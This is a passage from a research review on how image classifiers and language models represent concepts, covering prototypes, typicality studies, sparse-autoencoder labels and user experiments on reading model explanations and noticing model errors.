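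Designers often start from the assumption that prototypes suit people. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026), in *ProDG*, describe reasoning of the form "this looks like that" as intuitive. Their method makes prototypes for an image classifier without using its training data. An image generator produces pictures that strongly activate one channel, a component of the classifier's internal activity, and as little else as possible. They measure this at the spot where the channel is most active:

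purity = z / √(Σ zₖ²)

Here z is the activity of the chosen channel, and the sum runs over all the channels. If the chosen channel has an activity of 3 and the only other active channel has an activity of 4, the purity is 3/5.

A picture with a purity close to 1 is an extreme case, more like a dieter's ideal of a zero-calorie food than Rosch's typical bird. Evidence for Rosch's theory is therefore no reason to expect Borycki and colleagues' pictures to help. Those pictures would need separate tests, as would the average cases and typical parts that other designers call prototypes.

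### What a comparison of formats can show about categorization

Each of these studies changed something else along with the explanation format, so a format may have done better for that reason rather than because it matches how people categorize.

| Comparison | What else differed |
|---|---|
| Rules and weights | How much people had to remember, and how well each format matched the model |
| Signed and unsigned scores | Whether people knew which way each feature counted |
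| Examples and feature scores | The true answers for similar cases, and the layout |
| Neighbouring images and none | Four more pictures |
| Counterfactual and single feature | What would happen with another value |

These differences matter a great deal to anyone who wants to infer a theory of concepts from the result. A designer choosing between two finished displays can mostly ignore them, because if examples with true answers lead to better decisions, the designer can use those examples without knowing why they help.

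There is also a mathematical difficulty. Weights look like an alternative to prototypes, but for features with two values they can describe exactly the same thing. Take the prototype model from the learning experiments, with 1 on every feature as the prototype of category 1 and 0 on every feature as the prototype of category 2. Its odds in favour of category 1 are

ln[P / (1 − P)] = c · Σ wⱼ(2xⱼ − 1)

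Each feature adds a fixed amount if it is present and subtracts the same amount if it is absent. Someone who compares a case with two prototypes will therefore give the same answers as someone who adds up weights, so success with either weights or prototypes is not evidence that people aren't using the other method.

The studies support the view that people have several strategies and choose among them. Readers added up signed scores when they had them, followed a decision tree when they could see one, and otherwise fell back on a few features. This fits the laboratory evidence that people adapt their strategy to the category. A designer can therefore change how people reason about a model by changing the display, without first finding out how they reason about everyday categories such as birds.

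A fairer test of the theories would hold the information constant. With the lender's classifier, one group could learn the rule "at least three of the five features". Another could see the prototypes 11111 and 00000 and learn that every feature counts equally. Both explanations imply the right answer for all 32 applicants, so any difference in accuracy would come from the format. Hesitation and mistakes would also help distinguish the theories. People who compare applicants with prototypes should hesitate most over those with two or three features. People who rely on remembered cases should make mistakes when a new applicant closely resembles an old one who got the opposite answer, as Allen and Brooks's participants did.

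## How classifiers and language models represent concepts

The lender's classifier and the signature form had written rules, so a designer could find the right explanation by counting. A trained network turns each word or photograph into long lists of numbers called activations, one list for each layer, and computes its output from the last list. Because it has no written rule, researchers must infer what kind of concept it has from the activations, or from what happens when they change the activations.

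### Graded scores and polythetic categories

Almost every network is graded in a weak sense, because its score for "bird" is continuous and a small change to a photograph usually changes the score only a little. The arithmetic makes this true even of a network that has learned a strict definition. Only experiments can show whether the score also varies with how typical a bird people judge the animal to be, or with how much they doubt that it is a bird.

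Whether a category is polythetic is a separate question, and the answer depends on which features one has in mind. A single artificial neuron can compute the lender's three-of-five rule by adding up the features and subtracting 2.5:

h = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − 2.5

The neuron is active (h > 0) for the 16 accepted applicants and nobody else, so the category is monothetic when defined by the neuron's activity, even though it is polythetic when defined by the applicants' traits. Similarly, the extroverts in the sorting experiments had no visible trait in common but might share an underlying one. Finding one component inside a network that stands for a concept therefore doesn't show that the concept has a defining feature visible in the input.

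### Human categories and typicality ratings

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 language models with classic psychological data, including Rosch's typicality ratings and McCloskey and Glucksberg's borderline items. The data covered 1,049 items from 34 categories. They took the numbers each model uses to represent each item's word, then used a clustering program to divide the items into as many groups as there were human categories.

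The measure of agreement, adjusted mutual information, is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for a match no better than chance. The models averaged about 0.45 at the input layer, where a word has the same representation in every sentence. They averaged about 0.55 at whichever later layer did best, though choosing the best layer slightly inflates that score. BERT-large, an early model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

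Shani and colleagues measured how similar a model's representation of an item's name, such as "robin", was to its representation of the category's name, "bird", and correlated these similarities with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that, like those used in chatbots, generate text one word or part of a word at a time. The layers that separated the categories best matched the typicality ratings even less closely.

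This is weak agreement, but the test is narrow. At the input layer, a model hasn't yet computed anything about a word's context, so the numbers for "bird" are the same in "bird flu" and "early bird". They are therefore not a prototype of birds. Shani and colleagues also couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose internal numbers are not public.

They also scored each grouping on a combination of two costs, with a lower total being better:

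L = I(X; C) + β · (average squared distance of items from the centre of their group)

I(X; C) is the information that an item's group gives about which item it is, and β sets the balance between the two costs. The models' groups scored better than human categories, and Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively while people keep nuance. But the clustering program keeps items close to the centres of their groups, so it was already minimizing the second cost, which nobody had done for the human categories.

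Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, found much closer agreement using a different method. They gave Llama 3 70B a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", rather than a single word. Before this description, the prompt listed other descriptions paired with the right words. They then studied the activations from which the model predicts the missing word. With 24 example pairs, the model supplied the right word 89% of the time.

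A prototype rule applied to these activations sorted everyday objects into the categories people had given them with 91% accuracy. An exemplar rule did about as well, as it had for Battleday and colleagues' photographs. The activations also predicted people's ratings on 52 scales, such as the speed of different animals, with a median correlation of 0.82. They were less successful at predicting which of three pictured objects people would call the odd one out, matching 52% of choices. Guessing would match 33%, and disagreement among people limits any model to about 68%. The model did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture.

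These findings are compatible with weak typicality agreement, because Xu and colleagues didn't test typicality. A model might place the cheetah correctly on a scale of speed without treating the robin as a more typical bird than the penguin. A description also makes clear which meaning of an ambiguous word such as "bat" is intended.

Other researchers ask the model directly. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Heyman and Heyman in which ChatGPT's typicality ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.64. An earlier study by Misra and colleagues, which tested models on statements such as "football is a sport", had found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.41. Pedrotti and colleagues asked 365 Italian speakers and several models to list kinds of everyday things, such as kinds of dog, and found low agreement between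 the people and the models. About 18% of the most reliable model's answers, such as "red fir of California", never occur in a large collection of Italian text.

| Where the researchers looked | What they compared with people | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of an item's name to its category's name (Shani and colleagues) | Typicality | 0.38 for BERT, under 0.15 for most text generators |
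| Activations after a description (Xu and colleagues) | Ratings on scales such as speed | Median 0.82 |
| The model's answers (Heyman and Heyman) | Typicality | 0.60 to 0.64 |

When a model says in words how typical a bird is, it could be basing its rating on what people have written about typical birds. The rating is good evidence of how the model will answer such questions, but weak evidence of how it decides whether something is a bird.

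None of these results shows that membership is graded for a model. The clustering program put each item in exactly one group, and some members of a sharply defined category can be more typical than others, as with odd numbers. A more direct test would be to ask a model many times whether an olive is a fruit and compare the share of yes answers with the share among people.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces labelled components

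Single neurons in a trained network often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for better units. The most common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a small number of components. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give the standard form. If x is the list of activations at one layer, the autoencoder computes

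z = ReLU(xW)

and then rebuilds x as zD. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one component, and the matching row of D is the direction in which that component pushes the rebuilt activations. Training adjusts W and D to minimize

‖x − zD‖² + λR(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. R(z) is a penalty that grows as more components become active or as their activity gets stronger, and λ sets its weight. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images. It replaced the 768 numbers representing each image patch with 32,000 components, about eight of which were active at a time.

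The components come without names. To label one, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and have a language model write a phrase describing what those inputs share.

Labelling a component "wing" can't establish that it is a defining feature, active whenever there is a wing and inactive otherwise. The labelling procedure starts from the component's strongest activations, so it doesn't show what else activates the component weakly or which wings fail to activate it.

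*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats both concepts and components as sets of inputs. In its example, one component is active for every tiger and also for every car. A search for components that respond to tigers should include it, but "tiger" would be the wrong label for it because it also responds to cars.

### Absorption and splitting

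A component can also be inactive when its label applies. Suppose that a word beginning with S adds a direction s to a language model's activations, and that "snake" also adds a direction k, where s and k are perpendicular and have length 1. The activations for "snake" are then s + k. An autoencoder with one component for s and one for k can rebuild them by setting both to 1, for a total activation of 2. But if the second component instead pointed along (s + k)/√2, it could rebuild "snake" just as accurately by itself, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty on total activation would be lower, and the s component would stay at 0 even though "snake" begins with S.

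Training for sparsity favours an autoencoder whose "starts with S" component is active for "sofa" and "seven" but inactive for "snake", because the "snake" component already represents the first letter. Every word that activates the "starts with S" component does start with S, but a reader who takes the label as a definition will also expect the component to be active for "snake". When they find it inactive, they may wrongly conclude that the model has missed the word's first letter.

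Researchers call this feature absorption. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) measure it in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* using the probability that a general component is active when a more specific one is. For "starts with S" and "snake" in the example, that probability is zero. They also describe a soft form, in which a component for "tennis" weakens as the one for "tennis racket" strengthens. In the autoencoders they tested on images, both forms undermined the hierarchies of general and specific components.

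An autoencoder with many components may also split one concept into several. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes a hypothetical model that represents three colours and three shapes separately. Six components would be enough to describe this model, but a larger autoencoder might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle" or "blue square". The nine labels would be accurate, but they wouldn't show that the model treats colour and shape independently. A large enough autoencoder could give every training input its own component, which would make its dictionary of features a list of exemplars.

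### Components that need several descriptions

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) allows several descriptions for each neuron or autoencoder component instead of a single phrase. For each one, PRISM samples 1,000 passages from the top 1% of activations and sorts them into five clusters by meaning. A language model then describes each cluster. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning, responded to quantities and indefinite articles, among other things.

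To test a description of a component, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten passages that fit the description, then compared the component's activations on those passages with its activations on 1,000 random ones. The score is the probability that a fitting passage activates the component more than a random one does, so chance level is 0.5.

| Units described | Earlier method, one description | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
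|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in GPT-2 XL | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Autoencoder components, GPT-2 Small | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Autoencoder components, Gemma Scope | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

On average, PRISM's descriptions were no better than the earlier ones. Kopf and colleagues emphasize the last column, where the best of five attempts has an obvious advantage over a single one. The scores for autoencoder components are more troubling for anyone who relies on labels, because no method did much better than chance on these units, which are meant to be easy to interpret. Descriptions also fitted strong activations better than weak ones.

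Because PRISM uses exactly five clusters, a component with one meaning still gets five descriptions. PRISM therefore measures how similar the descriptions are to one another. In a small check with seven people and eight components, human judgments of similarity mostly agreed with these scores.

### Whether a category depends on any one component

A combination of components can be more precise than any one of them. Zhang and colleagues study groups of components that must be active together. Such a group amounts to a classical definition, with the components as the defining features. In their example, "tiger" activates three components. One of them also responds to cars, but the three together could still single out tigers.

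There is a proof that one component of the standard kind can pick out a category exactly only if a flat boundary can separate its members from everything else. A flat boundary can separate the lender's accepted applicants from the rest. It cannot separate the flagged signature forms, 10 and 01, from 00 and 11, because the two pairs have the same midpoint. Two components can pick out the flagged forms together if one is active when there is at least one signature and the other when there are fewer than two, since both are active only for those forms. Some categories cannot be picked out by any set of components that must all be active. For example, if an alarm sounds below 10 degrees and above 30, any such set that covers both ranges also covers 20 degrees. The alarm needs one component for cold and another for heat, and neither has to be active every time it sounds.

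Classifiers built on DINOv2 work more like a vote. Fel and colleagues write the score for each class as a weighted sum of component activations, and they found that recognizing objects used more of the components than outlining objects or judging depth. A component is indispensable only if the others can't add up to the threshold without it. That makes polythetic categories likely, but they measured the components' average contributions and didn't test whether any single component is indispensable to a class.

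### Concepts on curved surfaces

Even a set of components may be the wrong unit for describing a concept that varies continuously. Bhalla and colleagues collected activations from Llama 3.1 8B for days of the week, years, ages, temperatures and colours. The activations for each concept lay along a curve or curved surface, called a manifold, with similar meanings close together. The days of the week formed a ring.

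Suppose that the seven days lie evenly around a circle, with Monday at angle 0, and that two components give the position of each day:

z₁ = 1 + cos θ and z₂ = 1 + sin θ

Together, the components locate every day exactly. But the first component, z₁, is 2.00 for Monday, 1.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, 0.78 for Wednesday and Saturday, and 0.10 for Thursday and Friday. Someone who labels z₁ by its strongest example will call it "Monday", although it is one coordinate of each day's position on a ring.

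Bhalla and colleagues call this arrangement capture. An autoencoder captures a surface if one small, fixed group of components, S, can rebuild every point x on it to within an error ε:

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)Dᵢ‖ ≤ ε, summing over the components in S

The group may be no larger than the number of dimensions the surface needs, which is two for a circle. They prove that an idealized autoencoder with low enough error will achieve capture if its dictionary contains the right directions and no two directions in the dictionary overlap too much. For k dimensions, the largest overlap, measured as a cosine, must be below 1/(2k − 1), which is one third for a circle. Real autoencoders may well not meet this condition. In DINOv2's dictionary, Fel and colleagues found pairs of components that point in nearly opposite directions, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts.

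An autoencoder can also divide a surface among many components, each covering part of it. In shattering, each component handles its own region, such as one component per weekday. In dilution, many components overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole surface. When Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on Llama's activations, they mostly found dilution. Rebuilding a surface took far more components than the surface had dimensions. For calendar years, some components followed the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. A label such as "years ending in 7" could be accurate without showing that the model arranges years in order.

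To find out which components belong together, Bhalla and colleagues looked at which ones are active at the same time. They set sᵢ to 1 if component i is active and −1 if it isn't, and fitted the model

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here hᵢ reflects how often a component is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ how strongly two components tend to be active together after accounting for the others. Captured surfaces have positive values of J, because the same components are active throughout the surface. Shattered surfaces have negative values, because only one tile is active at a time, and diluted surfaces have a mixture. The method recovered the surfaces for temperature and colour, and found an unexpected one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still regard it as a workaround, because components with mixed roles make the groups unreliable.

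### Sums of mixtures

Fel and colleagues propose a geometry that is closer to prototype theory, which they call the Minkowski representation hypothesis. They suggest that each concept is a region whose corners are archetypes, or extreme examples, and that an activation is the sum of one point from each of a few regions:

x = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼaᵢⱼ, with every zᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ zᵢⱼ = 1 for each region i

Here aᵢⱼ is archetype j of region i. A patch of a rabbit photograph might be 90% "rabbit" and 10% "cat" in a region for animals, halfway between "left" and "right" in a region for position, and entirely "foreground" in a region for depth. The patch's activation would be the sum of these three mixtures.

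In this picture, the closer an item is to a concept's archetypes, the more it belongs to the concept, and anything between two members is also a member. The archetypes are at the edges of their regions, so they are more like ideals than averages.

The hypothesis fits how transformers, the usual architecture for language and vision models, process their input. Each attention head in a transformer takes a weighted average of information from different places in the input, with weights that add up to 1, and the network then adds the outputs of several heads. The hypothesis also has some experimental support. Ten archetypes per image were enough to rebuild DINOv2's activations at least as well as the sparse autoencoder did. But Fel and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and DINOv2's training explicitly matched images to learned prototypes, so archetypes may describe other models less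 well.

Even if the hypothesis is correct, the activations at one layer aren't enough to determine which regions the model uses. Adding every point of one triangle to every point of the same triangle turned upside down gives a regular hexagon. Adding three line segments in the right directions gives the same hexagon. A researcher who sees only the hexagon can't tell whether the model has two concepts with three archetypes each or three concepts with two each. Fel and colleagues think that earlier layers and attention weights may help settle such questions.

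### Whether there is a complete list of features

These methods assume different shapes for a model's concepts, but they all look for units from which to build a description. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that a complete set of such units may not exist. It accepts that networks represent many recognizable features as directions, but doubts that they represent everything this way.

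Some parts of a computation have no meaning outside it. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and listing the inputs that activate the counter would not explain what it is for. A system can also act on knowledge it never represents separately. If the chess program AlphaZero selects one move over another after a long search through possible continuations, the basis for that choice may be spread over the whole search, with no component that represents "better because it protects the king".

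The essay also borrows Wittgenstein's idea that meaning is use. It describes components in small language models that helped to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but whose strongest examples suggested something narrower. A label based on those examples would have missed what the components did in the sentences studied.

An incomplete description can still be useful. The essay itself points out that people can predict a calculator's answers from the rules of arithmetic without knowing how its circuits work. Researchers can also use approximate features to change a model's behaviour. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved Llama's activations from the centre of the "Wednesday" region to the centre of the "Thursday" region, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

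This reply has practical limits. Bhalla and colleagues argue that pushing along a single component is often unreliable because it moves the activations off the curved surface. A researcher who commented on the essay reported that many concepts in a large test responded poorly to steering. A partial list of features may be enough to find an example of dangerous behaviour, but not to prove that there is none.

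### A language model built from prototypes

Developers can decide in advance what form some of a model's concepts will take, instead of searching for them in the finished model. In *Prototype Language Models* (July 2026), Ley, Nguyen and colleagues built a language model that makes each prediction partly from prototypes. The model shares the name PRISM with Kopf and colleagues' unrelated method.

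Most of the model is an ordinary transformer. At the last step, it compares its final activations, z, with a bank of learned prototypes and keeps the few most similar ones. If pᵢ is a prototype and aᵢ its similarity to z, then

z = r + Σ aᵢpᵢ

where r is whatever the prototypes leave out. Multiplying by the output matrix W gives the score for every possible next token:

Wz = Wr + Σ aᵢ(Wpᵢ)

Each prototype adds a fixed pattern of scores, scaled by its similarity to the current context. After "it can be fixed with a little", the model gives high probability to words such as "help", "glue" and "patience". A developer can see how much each prototype contributed to each word.

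Training pulls each of these prototypes towards activations from real text, so that it becomes the centre of a cluster of similar contexts rather than a typical bird or chair. It doesn't have to match any one of those contexts. Because the model has many such centres, it falls between prototype theory and exemplar theory, as the Cobweb program does.

The models had between 130 million and 1.6 billion parameters, and on average they did better than comparable ordinary models or came within 2.5 percentage points of them. Developers could also remove an unwanted behaviour by suppressing the prototypes behind it. But the prototypes account only for the last step, after a conventional network has done most of the computation. When r is large, they don't account for much of that step either.

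If a model with prototypes and a model without them predict text about equally well, we can't tell from a model's performance which kind of concept it has.

### From a measurement to the concept behind an output

Information found in a model's activations is available to the model, but the model may not use it. Xu and colleagues found human-like representations when they asked a model to name things from descriptions, but they acknowledge that the model doesn't necessarily use these representations when it writes ordinary text.

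Interventions give stronger evidence than correlations because they can show causation. The weekday experiment showed that a position on the ring affects the model's answers. It showed this only for particular prompts, however, and the model might also reach the same answers in other ways.

The place where a component is active can be misleading too. Fel and colleagues found that DINOv2's most important components for recognizing an animal often included one that was active everywhere except on the animal. It looked like a background detector, but it stopped being active when they removed the animal from the picture. If a robin classifier used such a component, a heat map would highlight the branch the robin was sitting on, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on branches.

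Covering the branch and the bird separately would show which of them the label depends on. If it depends on the bird, many concepts still fit the result, including "has wings", "looks like a typical bird" and "looks like a robin in the training data". To tell these apart, researchers need cases that fit some of these concepts but not others, such as a bat, a penguin with its flippers out of view, or a bird unlike any the classifier has seen.

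## Whether users notice when a model's concept is wrong

A researcher can test what a classifier's label depends on, but most users see only the photograph, the label and the explanation. If the classifier's concept differs from theirs, they may apply the explanation to cases it doesn't fit, overlook unusual cases that the classifier gets wrong, or never suspect that the label depended on something irrelevant.

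The evidence for these failures is uneven. Researchers have observed people reading too much into explanations and overlooking a model's mistakes on unusual cases. They have also found that people did not rate a classifier lower when it seemed to use an irrelevant feature, which suggests but does not show that those people failed to notice. Mismatched concepts may explain these failures, but none of the experiments below measured how each participant categorizes and then checked whether the people whose concepts differed most from the model's missed the most errors.

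### Railway trespassers and their backgrounds

In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks, along with an AI system's decision about whether each situation was dangerous. Each photograph came with five other images that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. Anything that all five shared with the photograph was a clue to what the AI had based its decision on. Müller and Klausing simulated the AI, so they could choose what the images had in common.

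The experiment varied four features. For each one, either all five images matched the photograph or only two or three did. Three of the features matter to danger: how far the person is from the tracks, which way they are facing and what they are doing. The fourth, the background, doesn't matter, because all the pictures came from one railway testing facility and the backgrounds differed only superficially. A sound classifier would therefore produce images that match the photograph on the first three features and have a mixture of backgrounds. Each participant judged 128 cases, saying whether they agreed with the decision and then rating from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job.

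| Feature | Same in all five images | Varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

The small difference for background was not statistically significant. For 40 of the 59 people, the average ratings for same and varied backgrounds were less than five points apart. Another 14 preferred the same background by at least five points, and only 5 preferred variation by that much, although the explanation called for it. The small overall difference therefore didn't come from two large groups with opposite preferences cancelling each other out.

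When the five images varied in distance, participants gave higher ratings if the backgrounds were all the same, even though a classifier would produce that pattern if it had learned to recognize the place instead of the danger. When the images agreed on all three relevant features, a constant background did not affect the ratings.

Müller and Klausing had shown their participants an instruction video warning that example images can be too similar, which raises doubts about whether the AI will recognize other scenes. The images also gave strong evidence that the AI was not ignoring backgrounds. If half the pictures in a collection share a background and the AI ignores backgrounds, all five example images will show that background by chance only once in 2⁵ = 32 times, or about 3% of the time.

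Müller and Klausing suggest that participants judged whether the images showed what matters to danger, which is easier than working out what the AI was using, and ignored the background because it is irrelevant to danger. A single rating can't distinguish people who overlooked the repeated background from people who saw it and didn't mind. Asking whether the AI would decide correctly at another location might have distinguished them. The participants were also novices looking at still pictures, and the AI's decisions didn't depend on the background, so they never saw what can go wrong when an AI relies on it.

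This result weakens the case for replacing single-feature explanations with examples. Examples helped in some of the user studies, and people do compare new things with remembered ones. But readers have to work out what a set of examples has in common, and they rely on their own beliefs about which features matter. In the railway case, an accurate explanation that named one feature, "because of the background", would have been much harder to overlook.

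Examples have exposed irrelevant features in earlier studies. Müller and Klausing point out that those features were usually easy to isolate in a small patch of an image, such as a watermark on a medical scan, whereas users have to infer a background from its repetition across images. They expect real cases to be harder than theirs, since the images might share only sunny weather or a rural setting.

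### Expecting machines to categorize as people do

*Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (Mueller, 2020) offers a general reason for such mistakes. People assume that an AI system's intelligence works like their own, which Mueller calls cognitive anthropomorphism. People can usually recognize an object in a line drawing, at an odd angle or when it is partly hidden, and they can often tell that a blurred shape is a person. All of these changes can impair image classifiers, but someone who recognizes a blurred picture easily has no reason to expect the classifier to have trouble with it.

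Labels can mislead in the same way. A popular set of 1,000 training categories includes more than 100 kinds of dog but no category for dogs in general. A classifier trained on these categories has to label an unfamiliar dog as a particular breed. A user who sees the label "Chesapeake Bay retriever" may assume that the classifier has ruled out other breeds, as an expert would.

Mueller's paper is a commentary on earlier research, and the classifiers it discusses are old. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested the general idea on a language model. Participants made economic choices about risk, waiting, sharing and strategy. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if their predictions were close. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average person's choice than to GPT-4o's.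 People also tended to expect GPT-4o to choose what they had chosen themselves.

He and colleagues describe both habits with one formula:

prediction = ρa + (1 − ρ)A + rb

Here a is the choice the person would make, A is the average person's choice, and b is the AI's choice minus A. The number ρ measures how far people project themselves onto the AI, and r measures how much of b they anticipate. Someone with accurate beliefs has ρ = 0 and r = 1. Suppose the average person would invest $40, the reader would invest $60, and the AI invests $80, so b is $40. With ρ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the reader predicts 30 + 20 + 10 = $60, which happens to be the reader's own choice and is $20 too low.

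Experience with generative AI didn't make predictions more accurate. People projected themselves onto other people about as strongly as onto AI, but their predictions about people were much more accurate, presumably because people resemble one another. The experiment concerned preferences, so it supports Mueller's general claim more than the part about classification.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

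If readers fill gaps with their own assumptions, they should also have trouble telling what an explanation leaves out. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people and simple models that predicted chronic disease risk. Each participant saw four explanations: a chart of each feature's importance, a plot of how the prediction changed with two features, a counterfactual, and the model itself. For each explanation, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled only one of the two.

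For example, a chart might rank glucose, body mass index (BMI) and insulin by importance. One of the open statements was that raising someone's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The chart didn't show whether higher values raised or lowered the risk, so the right answer was that nobody could infer this from it.

On the statements that the explanation settled, 85% of people were right with the plot, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. They did much worse on the statements it left open, where the best result was 39%, for counterfactuals. Guessing among the three answers would give 33%.

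Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations are easier to misread when they are easy to understand. The comparison with counterfactuals fits this conclusion, but the comparison with the model itself doesn't, because people found the model hard to understand yet read too much into it about as often as they did with the importance chart and the plot. The results on confidence are more worrying for oversight, because with the importance chart and the model itself, people who had read in something extra were more confident than people who had recognized the explanation's limits.

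Many participants probably knew that a high BMI is linked to diabetes and may have answered from that knowledge. If so, their mistake was a less serious failure of reading, but they still relied on what they knew about diabetes rather than what they knew about the model.

### Transparent models and unusual apartments

Someone who reads an explanation correctly and can predict the model's output may still miss its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight. Some people saw its formula, with a weight for each feature, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so only the presentation of the model differed.

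The first experiment tested people on ten ordinary New York apartments, followed by two with more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the model priced much too high. People who saw the two-feature formula best predicted the model's prices. But people who saw a formula were less likely than people who saw no formula to correct the model on the two odd apartments. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

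Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people didn't notice what was odd about the apartment because the formula gave them so much to look at. In the third experiment, people estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who then saw a formula corrected its mistakes better than before. In the fourth, some participants saw a short note saying that the apartment's configuration was unusual, which essentially removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

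In these experiments, a simple, transparent model made users better at predicting its output but worse at detecting its errors, so the explanation format that does best on a forward simulation test could still be the wrong one for catching mistakes. The mistakes also occurred on atypical cases. A formula that adds money for each bathroom looks sensible for ordinary apartments, where extra bathrooms usually come with extra bedrooms, but not for an apartment that has only the extra bathrooms.

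### Generalizing from one answer to the next

People who use a language model see it answer some questions and decide which others to trust it with. They rarely see a formula or a list of features. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 18,972 examples of this kind of generalization. A participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. Most random pairs of questions produced no revision, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to. They found that revisions were fairly predictable from the text of the questions, and that people were more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one.

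They then compared these expectations with the results of eight language models, using the score

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and b is the person's belief that it will be right. The number α sets how much a wrong answer matters. Someone who will use the model only if they are at least 99% sure of it has an α of 99, because α/(1 + α) is then 0.99. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, at 0.57. At the 99% threshold it had the worst, at 0.379, behind a much weaker model called Alpaca at 0.392. GPT-4 was right more often, and this made people confident about questions it would get wrong.

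The differences at the high threshold are small, and Vafa and colleagues estimated people's beliefs about these eight models with a program trained on the survey instead of asking about each model directly. All eight models are also long out of date. Still, the examples show how a model's abilities can fail to follow human categories. Llama 2 70B could work out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps, but failed on another question with almost the same wording. A person would put both questions in one category and expect anyone who can answer one to be able to answer the other.

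A more recent paper, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), complicates this account. In its experiment, 577 Americans saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complicated ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, which would earn them $0.50 for each success. If people judge machines by human standards of difficulty, a tool that fails on simple diagrams should worry them more than one that fails on complicated diagrams.

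Bids fell as the number of failures rose, from $0.27 to $0.24 to $0.21. But people bid $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complicated ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that the two patterns were equally easy to spot, so participants could learn a nonhuman pattern as well as a human one. Before bidding, participants also saw a summary that included the percentage of errors, which may have drawn their attention to the total. In a questionnaire, participants did expect AI to be slightly less useful after failures on simple diagrams than after failures on complicated ones.

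The two studies may be compatible. Someone who has seen only one answer has little choice but to generalize by human categories, while someone who has seen ten, arranged in order of difficulty, can see where the tool fails. If so, showing users a clear pattern of failures may be more useful than making the failures look human.

### Whether a stated reason predicts other answers

A language model can also explain its answer in words. If it judges that a patient has heart disease and gives the patient's age as the reason, a reader should be able to guess its answer for a similar but younger patient. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from datasets on health, income, moral dilemmas and other subjects. In most datasets, the two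 cases in a pair differed in one or two features. Predictors knew the model's answer to the first case and guessed its answer to the second, once without the model's explanation and once with it.

Mayne and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise in accuracy from 80% to 86% counts as a 30% gain, because it covers 6 of the 20 points that were missing. Gains ranged from 11% to 37% across models. A model's own explanations also worked slightly better than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that its explanations contained some information about it that the other models lacked.

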